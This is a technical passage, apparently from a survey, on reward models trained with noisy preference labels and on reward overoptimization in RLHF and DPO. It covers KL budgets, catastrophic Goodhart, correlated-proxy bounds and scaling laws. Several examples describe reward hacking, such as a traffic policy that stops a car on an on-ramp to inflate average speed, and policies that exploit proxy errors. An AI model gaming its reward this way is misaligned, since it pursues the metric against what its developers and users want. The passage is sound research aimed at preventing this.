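Correction removes the bias, but more labels are still needed. At a flip rate of 40%, the formula multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 3 and subtracts twice the loss for the opposite one. Each label therefore has a larger effect on the model, whether or not it is right, and the right labels outweigh the wrong ones only on average.

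Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on film reviews. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped at random, and used a sentiment classifier as the gold reward. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 with the noisy labels and 0.99 with clean ones, while corrected DPO scored 0.99 with the noisy labels. When they trained a separate reward model and optimized a policy against it, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

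They also tried a more cautious loss, which adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. Label errors have already weakened the recorded preference, and this loss weakens it again. With ε = 0.2, the recorded 74% becomes a target of about 64%, so the cautious loss can reduce pressure when labels are noisy. It scored 0.83 in the DPO test, worse than no adjustment, and 0.87 with the separate reward model, better than no adjustment but worse than the correction. So when errors are random and their rate is known, strengthening the learned preference can work better than weakening it. However, the test favored the correction, because the researchers had created the errors themselves and had removed pairs of nearly equal quality.

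### When the flip rate varies

The correction depends on using the right flip rate. If errors are uniform, a developer can estimate their rate from the data, and Natarajan et al. and Chowdhury et al. both suggest tuning it by cross-validation. But when some pairs are easier to judge than others, no single rate is right for all of them.

Take the earlier example in which raters err on 2% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, and suppose the developer corrects everything with the average rate of 21%. On both kinds of pair, 90% of careful raters would prefer the same answer:

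| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| True preference | 90% | 90% |
| Share of recorded labels | 88% | 58% |
| Target after correction at 21% | 116% | 64% |

A preference of 116% is impossible, so the corrected loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, and nothing in it stops the reward model from widening the gap without limit. On the hard pair, the correction restores only part of the preference strength that the errors removed. A uniform correction therefore exaggerates preferences where the labels were good and leaves them too weak where the labels were bad.

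Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that each item's flip rate generally can't be determined from noisy labels alone. If 58% of raters prefer an answer, this may be a strong preference with many mistakes or a weak preference with none. In their method, a model predicts two flip rates for each answer, one per direction, and adjusts them until the corrected labels match a small set of trusted labels across similar answers. The reward model then trains on the corrected loss, which is unbiased if the predicted rates are right and each answer's two rates sum to less than one.

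What counts as an error also depends on the trusted labels. One example in the paper contrasts a practical answer with a more empathetic one. The paper describes both as appropriate, but it takes the practical answer as truly better and treats raters who prefer the other as a source of noise. If those raters wanted empathy, CleanRM would remove a real preference and then train the policy more confidently on the one that remained.

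Developers could instead try to discard wrong labels, for instance by dropping those with the highest loss, but this works poorly when preferences are weak. Liang and colleagues consider two pairs with true preferences of 60% and a flip rate of 30%. A wrong label is certain to have a higher loss than a right one only if the model's predictions are already within 4 percentage points of their final values, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Filtering is even harder when errors depend on a feature of the items, such as how similar they are. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that methods designed for uniform noise often miss such errors, because the errors' pattern looks like part of the preference.

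### Noise already lowers the pressure

Most reward models train without any correction, so label errors reduce the pressure on the policy before the developer adjusts anything. The policy responds to gaps between scores, and a score gap is the log-odds of a preference. A 90% preference has log-odds of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. After 20% of the labels flip, the recorded 74% has log-odds of 1.05. The table shows what this does to a policy whose reference version gives both answers equally often:

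| λ | Policy picks A, no flips | Policy picks A, 20% flips | KL divergence, no flips | KL divergence, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 89% | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At λ = 1, the policy moves about a third as far as it would with error-free labels. The flips have the same effect on this pair as raising λ from 1 to 2.1. At λ = 0.1, the flips make almost no difference, because even the smaller gap is ten times λ. The automatic limit that label errors place on the policy's movement is therefore weakest when the developer is optimizing hardest.

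Random flips also compress large reward gaps more than small ones. With ε = 0.2, no gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however strongly careful raters prefer one answer. Suppose 90% of them would reject a medical answer with a minor fault and 99% would reject one with a dangerous fault. Without flips, the faults lower the reward by 2.20 and 4.60 points. With flips, they lower it by 1.05 and 1.35, so the dangerous fault is penalized only slightly more than the minor one.

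When a developer adds up rewards for several dimensions, the compression also changes their relative influence. Suppose answer A is better on correctness and answer B is better on tone, each with a true preference of 90%, and both dimensions have a weight of 0.5. Error-free labels would produce a tie. If the flip rate is 5% for correctness and 20% for tone, the learned gaps are 1.82 and 1.05, and at λ = 0.1 the policy picks the more correct answer 98% of the time. The label noise has reduced the influence of tone, even though its weight is unchanged. A developer who then halves that weight because raters disagree about tone reduces its influence a second time for the same noise, unless another step, such as rescaling every reward to the same spread, has undone the first reduction.

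DPO has a similar built-in discount. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale s for the raters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / s))

A larger s brings every choice closer to 50/50, most visibly for pairs that were already close. Combining this formula with the optimal policy for a given λ shows that the coefficient in DPO's loss equals λ/s. The usual derivation sets s to 1, so the coefficient appears to be λ alone. Preference data can't separate λ from s. A coefficient of 0.1 could mean λ = 0.1 with s = 1, or λ = 0.2 with s = 2.

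If raters become twice as noisy and the developer leaves the coefficient alone, the effect is the same as doubling λ, which halves the policy's target change in log-odds. To keep λ constant, the developer would have to halve the coefficient. Raising the coefficient on noisy data, as the proposal to match pressure to reliability might suggest, reduces the target change further.

### Slower learning

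DPO's coefficient is an awkward way to control pressure because it also multiplies the gradient, which changes the size of each training step. In theory a smaller coefficient lets the policy move farther from the reference, but it also makes the policy move more slowly. Kruzhilov trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 preferences with plain gradient descent and varied only the coefficient. The policy ended 0.54 nats per token from the reference at a coefficient of 0.01, and 0.83 at 0.002. With a much smaller coefficient, the policy hardly moved because the gradients were too weak for the policy to get far in the available training time.

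Adam, a common optimizer, mostly cancels this effect by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradients. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is nearly complete for coefficients between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range. With plain gradient descent, the problem isn't visible in the loss curve. Two runs with different coefficients and step sizes had almost the same validation loss, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference, and their win rates on a standard chat benchmark differed by 14 percentage points. Anyone who adjusts the coefficient to suit the reliability of the labels should therefore measure the KL divergence directly.

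Small reward gaps slow down ordinary reinforcement learning too. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores differ across the answers the policy is likely to write. When the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat and the policy improves slowly, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If noise cuts every gap from 2.20 to 1.05, the variance falls to 23% of its former value, and this lower bound on training time rises by a factor of about 1.6.

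Their experiments show how much this can matter in a short run. They trained Pythia-2.8B against several reward models, using a stronger reward model as the gold reward. One reward model ranked all answers perfectly but had a variance of only 0.11. The others ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly and had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The gold reward rose significantly more slowly under the perfect ranking than under the less accurate models. After one epoch, its increase correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.

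Accuracy mattered more in longer runs. With the imperfect rewards, the gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues also found that accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. A reward that random errors have only compressed is closer to the low-variance reward that ranks perfectly. It makes training slow, but training for longer or lowering λ in response isn't necessarily risky. The risk comes from rewards that rank answers wrongly, and a developer can't identify those from low variance alone.

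### One label and many labels

A reward learned from many labels can be reliable even when each label is not. Suppose the flip rate is 40%, so that two raters agree on only 52% of comparisons. One label is right 60% of the time, but the majority of 101 independent labels is right 98% of the time. Developers rarely collect that many labels for one pair, and they don't have to, because a reward model pools evidence from similar pairs. If thousands of comparisons involve a missing safety warning, the model can learn what the warning is worth even though many of the labels are wrong.

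*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes DPO and related methods on idealized data in which the examples form two clusters with opposite preferences. It proves that if the clusters are well separated and there are enough labels, the trained model ranks new pairs almost perfectly even when the flip rate is close to 50%. The gap between the highest tolerable flip rate and 50% shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. Reaching the same accuracy takes far more labels when the clusters overlap.

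The reliability of the learned reward therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on agreement. In the random-flip model, n labels with agreement A are worth about n × (2A − 1) error-free ones. A dimension with 100,000 labels and 63% agreement has the equivalent of 26,000 error-free labels, while one with 10,000 labels and 86% agreement has the equivalent of 7,200. If the two are equally hard to learn, the first has the more reliable reward despite its lower agreement. A limit based on agreement alone would restrain the first dimension more, and it would stay the same if the developer collected a million more labels. A KL budget that depends on the amount of data avoids this mistake.

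All of this requires the labels to cover the kinds of answer the policy will write and the errors to be random on every kind of question. A low average flip rate doesn't guarantee the second. If raters choose the longer, worse answer 60% of the time on one type of question, the majority of 101 independent labels is wrong 98% of the time.

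## Theory: when an imperfect reward stops helping

Even after training on many labels, a reward model still scores some answers incorrectly. Whether more optimization does harm depends mainly on which answers those are. A large error spread evenly over all answers does less damage than a small error that the policy can increase.

### Independent errors

Suppose an answer's proxy reward is its true quality plus an independent error, with quality and error both normally distributed across the reference policy's answers. Let true quality have a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's reliability ρ is the share of its variance that comes from true quality, so the proxy's standard deviation is 1/√ρ.

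On average, the answer that best-of-n sampling selects scores m/√ρ above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. In this model each extra point of proxy reward is worth ρ points of true quality, as Gao and colleagues showed, so

expected gain in true quality = ρ × m/√ρ = √ρ × m

| Samples n | Expected maximum m | Gain at ρ = 0.8 | Gain at ρ = 0.4 |
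|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 2.05 |

Low reliability makes quality rise more slowly with n but never makes it fall. At ρ = 0.4, it takes about 3,000 samples to match the quality that 100 samples achieve at ρ = 0.8. A developer who responded to low reliability by cutting n from 100 to 16 would lose about 0.5 standard deviations of quality and prevent no harm.

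Training with a KL penalty gives a similar result. The optimal policy's multiplier, exp(reward/λ), equals exp(quality/λ) × exp(error/λ). Because quality and error are independent, the second factor does not change the distribution of quality, and average quality rises by 1/λ whatever the reliability. The noise only moves the policy further from the reference policy. With λ = 0.5, quality rises by two standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 2.5 nats if ρ = 0.8 and 5 nats if ρ = 0.4. Under a fixed KL budget K, the gain is √(2ρK), so even with independent error, the same budget yields less improvement on a noisier dimension.

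Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of quality and light-tailed (extreme errors are at least exponentially rare), and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit.

### Extreme errors

The guarantee fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could copy the reference 99% of the time and otherwise write answers with errors above 1,000. This would add at least 10 points to its average proxy reward at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A second policy that wrote answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times would gain the same 10 points at 0.0003 nats. Neither policy would write better answers than the reference.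 If the errors were instead normal with standard deviation 1, the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

Any KL budget, however small, therefore allows a policy with a huge proxy reward and no improvement in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Selecting answers by reward can also fail. If a developer keeps only answers above a reward threshold and the errors have a much heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to the reference level, because an extreme score is far more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme quality.

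The reward models they examined looked light-tailed. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, although its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence but only about 0.02 points of reward.

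A reward with fixed limits, such as a scale from 0 to 4, cannot be heavy-tailed, so capping the reward is a direct remedy. The drawback is that real quality is sometimes extreme, and a capped reward doesn't distinguish between outcomes beyond the cap. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, receives the same penalty for a huge loss as for an even larger one. Agreement between raters does little to show whether a cap is necessary, because raters seldom see the rare answers that matter.

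### Errors that depend on the answer

If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimization would not make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, and Kwa and colleagues suspect it fell because the errors depend on quality.

The paper gives an example in which the error still averages zero at every level of quality. Answers within one standard deviation of average quality receive an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers receive their true score. If the developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold, their average quality peaks at about 0.74 when the threshold is near 1 and drops to about 0.34 when the threshold is 3. At that threshold, about 97% of the selected answers are near-average ones with large positive errors. As the threshold keeps rising, average quality approaches 0 according to the paper and 1 according to direct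 calculation, but in either case it stops growing. Something similar could happen if a reward model recognized excellent and terrible answers but struggled with those in between.

A reward model's errors can also grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, even if the raters agreed on every label. Let s be an answer's length in standard deviations above the reference average. Suppose the reward model has learned that length adds 0.5s to quality, while the true contribution is 0.5s − 0.1s². For answers within one standard deviation of average length, the two differ by at most 0.1, too little for most comparisons to reveal. But true quality peaks at s = 2.5, and at s = 5 the answer is no better than one of average length, although its reward is 2.5 points higher.

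Even a constant error can do harm once the policy runs out of real improvements. Suppose true quality is content minus half the padding, but the proxy reward is content plus half the padding. Content can rise from 0 to 1 and padding from 0 to 2. Training first adds half a unit of padding for each unit of content, until content reaches its limit. True quality is then 0.75 and the proxy reward is 1.25. After that, only padding can increase, so the proxy reward rises to 2 while true quality falls back to 0.

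### Stopping by the angle between rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that this pattern is common in small decision problems. The paper represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, optimizing the proxy from inside the solid also raises the true reward at first. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward. In the example above, the face is the limit on content.

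Their rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × steepest possible gain per unit of distance

In the padding example, the angle is 53 degrees and its sine is 0.8. The proxy rises at its steepest rate until content reaches the limit, then at 45% of that rate. Because 45% is below the 80% threshold set by the sine, training stops at the corner, where true quality is highest.

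The rule protects against every true reward within the angle, so it often stops too early. If padding actually added 0.2 per unit, the true reward would be only 15 degrees from the proxy. But a developer who could rule out only angles above 53 degrees would still stop at the corner, where quality is 1.1, when 1.4 was available.

Karwowski and colleagues tested many combinations of small environments and randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Their stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. Because the rewards were random, 19.3% is not an estimate of how often this happens to language models. If the angle is larger than the developer's bound, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating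 the angle by comparing the proxy with an expensive but trusted evaluation, such as expert judgment.

### A bound based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a quantity that is easier to measure, the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward across the reference policy's answers. Under the independent-error model, r = √ρ. A high r does not guarantee safety. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes when cars drive as people do. But a policy trained to maximize average speed stopped a car on an on-ramp so that the highway traffic could flow freely, and the cars behind it waited indefinitely.

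They measure the distance from the reference policy with the χ² divergence (chi-squared divergence). For each answer, take the difference between its new and reference probabilities, square it, divide by the reference probability, and add up the results:

χ² = Σ (p_new − p_ref)² / p_ref

If the reference gives two answers equally often and the new policy picks one of them 90% of the time, χ² is 0.4²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 0.64.

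Now put both rewards in standard units, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain is

e = proxy − r × true reward

Under the reference policy, e has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². Moving to the new policy changes its average by Σ e × (p_new − p_ref). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a sum of products can be, implies that this change is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². The change also equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Rearranging gives the bound:

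true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

At χ² = 1, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations to guarantee any true improvement if r = 0.9, and by more than 0.87 if r = 0.5. The largest possible guarantee is also smaller for the worse proxy, despite the factor 1/r, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². At χ² = 1, that maximum is 0.63 for r = 0.9 and 0.27 for r = 0.5.

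The square root of 1 − r² is the sine of the angle whose cosine is r, so the bound has the same form as the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues: the proxy gain has to outpace the distance moved. But this bound uses the total distance from the reference policy and gives more weight to movement toward answers that the reference rarely produces.

For best-of-n sampling without ties, χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table compares the bound with the gain under independent normal errors:

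| n | Proxy gain | √χ² | True gain at r = 0.9, independent errors | Lower bound at r = 0.9 | True gain at r = 0.5, independent errors | Lower bound at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.77 | −0.50 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 1.59 | 0.66 | 0.88 | −1.13 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 2.26 | −0.61 | 1.25 | −7.14 |

With r = 0.9, the guarantee holds up to somewhat more than 50 samples, and with r = 0.5, it holds only up to five. If the errors were independent, quality could keep rising at the same correlations. So r determines how far a developer can optimize without knowing what kind of error the proxy contains, but r alone doesn't determine whether more optimization helps.

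The bound is less pessimistic in the length example, where the proxy and true quality have a correlation of 0.96 across reference answers with normally distributed lengths. If training lengthens all answers by the same amount, the guarantee ends at a shift of about 2 standard deviations, shortly before true quality peaks at 2.5.

This bound is the best theoretical support for matching optimization pressure to the quality of the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues turn it into a training objective that subtracts a penalty proportional to √(1 − r²) × √χ² from the proxy reward, so for the same χ², the penalty is about twice as large at r = 0.5 as at r = 0.9. But the bound can be too conservative. They show that for any r strictly between 0 and 1, there are cases where some policy improves on the reference policy on both the proxy and the true reward, yet the bound never rises above zero.

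The choice of χ² over KL matters most for unusual answers. If the new policy writes an answer 1,000 times as often as the reference did, the KL divergence weights it by the logarithm of that ratio, about 7, whereas χ² weights it by roughly the full 1,000. In the language-model experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy learned from a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The median gold reward over five runs was 16.37 for the reference, 9.16 with no penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty, using the best coefficient for each penalty. The two penalties differed more clearly in reliability. Against the reference, the χ² policies won 52% to 54% of comparisons in every run, while one of the five KL runs won only 12%.

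For a chatbot that writes a single answer, comparing the probabilities of answers is enough. An agent that acts over many steps also needs a limit on the situations it reaches, because small changes in its actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly lower insulin doses led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing only differences in actions cannot, in general, guarantee an improvement.

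### Training for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with a given r and train the policy to do well under it. In standard units, the true reward is r times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst case is that the remainder falls as much as possible wherever the policy has moved in ways that the proxy gain does not account for:

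true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

This improves on the earlier bound because it no longer treats movement that raised the proxy as unexplained. The guaranteed gain rises from 0.71 to 0.78 for best-of-10 at r = 0.9, and the worst case improves from −7.14 to −4.42 for best-of-100 at r = 0.5.

They compared the resulting method with that of Laidlaw and colleagues on the same five tasks. Higher numbers are better throughout, and the worst-case columns are in standard units, with the reference policy at 0:

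| Task | True reward: reference | True reward: earlier method | True reward: robust method | Worst case: earlier method | Worst case: robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
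| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The robust method had the better worst case on every task, but the lower true reward on three of the five. That comparison favors the earlier method, because its settings were chosen using the true reward. Even the robust policies had worst cases below zero, so none was guaranteed to beat the reference, although all of them beat it on the true reward. The worst-case figures also leave out behavior that the reference never showed, and r provides no information about it.

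Developers who use the method need a reasonable estimate of r, because results depended heavily on the value assumed. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case result. On the tomato task, values from 0.2 to 0.6 produced true rewards of 6.7 to 8.2. At 0.1, and at 0.7 or above, the true reward was about 1 or less, far below the reference policy's 5.96.

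### Why agreement cannot supply r

Validity, which r measures, is how closely a score tracks what the developer wants. Agreement between raters is the obvious substitute for r because developers often have it already, but it measures reliability instead.

Suppose that the variance in one rater's scores has three uncorrelated sources: 30% comes from true quality, 30% from a liking for long answers that all raters share, and 40% from individual noise. Two raters' scores then have a correlation of 0.6, because the shared bias counts as agreement. A developer who assumed independent errors would estimate r as √0.6 = 0.77, but it is √0.3 = 0.55. Collecting more ratings increases this overestimate. The average score from very many raters has a reliability of almost 1, so no penalty seems necessary, but its correlation with true quality is only 0.71.

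Low agreement doesn't mean that r is low either. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.2 and the errors are independent, its correlation with true quality is 0.45. The average of twenty such ratings correlates with it at 0.91.

When raters want different things, each group has its own r. Suppose two equally large groups each have consistent preferences, and their scores have the same spread and a correlation of c. A reward that averages the two groups' scores has a correlation of √((1 + c)/2) with each, which is 0.87 if c = 0.5 and 0.71 if c = 0. If one group is larger, the average is closer to its preferences. The same amount of optimization can then be safe by the majority's standards but harmful by the minority's, so a penalty based on the majority's r would not protect the minority.

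Estimating r requires a sample of the reference policy's answers with trusted scores, such as those from experts or a factual check. Liu and colleagues suggest calculating a confidence interval for r and using its lower end to be cautious. With 100 answers and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. Random errors in the trusted scores make the estimate too low, while a bias the experts share with the original raters makes it too high.

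One measurement also isn't enough, because r describes only the sampled answers. The bound works with any starting policy, so a developer can pause training, score a sample of the current policy's answers and calculate r again. In the length example, r starts at 0.96, falls to 0.58 once average length has risen by 2 standard deviations, and reaches zero at 2.5, the point where more length stops helping.

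## Experiments with simulated raters and known label noise

Researchers need to know which labels are wrong to measure how wrong labels affect a policy, and they don't know this with human raters. They therefore use a large gold reward model as a simulated rater and train a smaller proxy reward model on its labels. They can flip any share of those labels and measure the effect on the gold reward. Because all the labels come from one reward model, these experiments cover random error but not the biases that people share or real differences in what people want.

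### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, proxies with 3 million to 3 billion, and in most experiments a policy with 1.2 billion. They expressed the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward over the reference:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (a − b × d)

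reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how quickly the improvement runs out. Both can vary with the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. If a is 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves it from 20 nats of KL divergence to 106.

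The labels in these experiments contained no errors, because they always favored the answer the gold model scored higher. Two copies of the gold model would have agreed on every pair, yet the gold reward still fell. Perfect agreement between raters therefore doesn't make unlimited optimization safe. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

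Label noise could change such a curve in several ways. Suppose that with clean labels a is 1 and b is 0.2, and the developer uses best-of-n sampling:

| Effect of the noise | KL divergence at the peak | Gain at the peak | Gain at 6.25 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| a and b both fall by 30% | 6.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Only a falls, by 30% | 3.06 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Only b changes, rising by 50% | 2.78 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

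Noise lowers quality at 6.25 nats in every case, so measuring quality only there can't show whether the peak has moved. The developer needs to know this to choose a KL budget. If both coefficients fall together, the old budget is still best, and cutting it to 3 nats would reduce the gain from 0.88 to 0.79. If only one changes, the best budget is about half as large.

Gao and colleagues link the coefficient a to independent error and b to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar answers, which suggests that random noise would mainly lower a. If random flips act like independent error, they wouldn't cause a decline by themselves, but they can make the peak come earlier because the policy gains less from each step while the harm from unfamiliar answers stays the same.

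### What moves the peak when labels are clean

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the coefficient a was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while b fell as the proxies grew. According to the formula, the gold reward therefore peaks higher, and at a larger KL divergence, when the proxy is larger. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started better, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

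More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, although the coefficients followed no clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Increasing from one pass through 2,000 comparisons to four lowered the loss on held-out comparisons only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. If the earlier rule for random flips applies here, a flip rate of 25% would quadruple the number of labels needed to do clearly better than guessing.

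Whatever the value of λ, the KL penalty did not measurably increase the gold reward at a given KL divergence, so it worked like early stopping. It did increase the proxy reward at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, raising λ on an unreliable dimension helps only when the policy would otherwise go past the peak in gold reward, and a developer who can locate that peak could stop training there instead.

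Collecting fresh labels during training may be a way to move the peak itself. Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen if a developer divided the distance d equally among k rounds and trained a new reward model before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the gain becomes

gain = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

The peak then moves out in proportion to the number of rounds, k, so four rounds would allow four times the distance, or sixteen times the KL divergence. They didn't test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds are very short.

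Methods without a separate reward model show a similar rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. They used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. With loose KL limits, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

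### How the budget should grow with the data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that with M comparisons and a budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Raising the budget K beyond about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no further gain. The budget should therefore grow with log M, which means that ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats to it.

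The result comes from a simple model. Every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p, and the reference policy picks among the relevant answers without regard to their reward. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can then gain more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit in terms of K follows from an inequality that relates KL divergence to averages of exponentials. For any positive number t, it gives

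gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This equals the gain in the earlier model of normal errors when the proxy is perfect.

The limit in terms of M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average a share p of those are relevant to the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. The policy therefore can't beat a rule that always picks the best relevant answer among those compared. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which leads to the term log(1 + 2pM).

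To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, they can completely rank 774 answers. For each prompt, the policy randomly draws up to exp(K) of the relevant answers and picks the one ranked highest. Choosing one of s answers this way uses at most log s nats, so the policy stays within its budget, and its gain is close to σ√(2 log s) when s is large. Because the ranking covers only about √(2M) answers, the logarithm is about half as large as in the upper limit. For large datasets and budgets, the gain is therefore within a factor of about √2 of the limit.

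They then add noise through the Bradley–Terry model, so raters make more mistakes on close pairs than on easy ones. The upper limit stays the same. The policy now ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons that it won, and as the number of answers grows, the loss from ranking errors shrinks toward zero. The square-root-logarithmic form therefore still holds, but the proof gives little idea of how large the loss is in practice. If the noise scale equals σ, the proof's bound on the loss at 300,000 comparisons is thousands of times larger than any possible gain.

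The theorem also gives an upper limit on gold reward but doesn't show that gold reward falls when K is too large. In the proof, the proxy is the expected gold reward given all the labels, so the policy's expected proxy and gold rewards are always equal. Raising K beyond what the data support then neither helps nor hurts. Gold reward can fall only if the reward model misjudges answers in a way the policy can exploit, and the theorem doesn't cover how fast such errors grow.

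### Testing the rule with clean and noisy labels

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 answers to each, and split these into 300 pairs per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, tried best-of-n for many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

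In the noisy version, they drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability for the two gold scores. This reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. They tried several formulas for how the peak gain grows with M, each with two adjustable constants. The table shows how much of the variation each formula explained (R²):

| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
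| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

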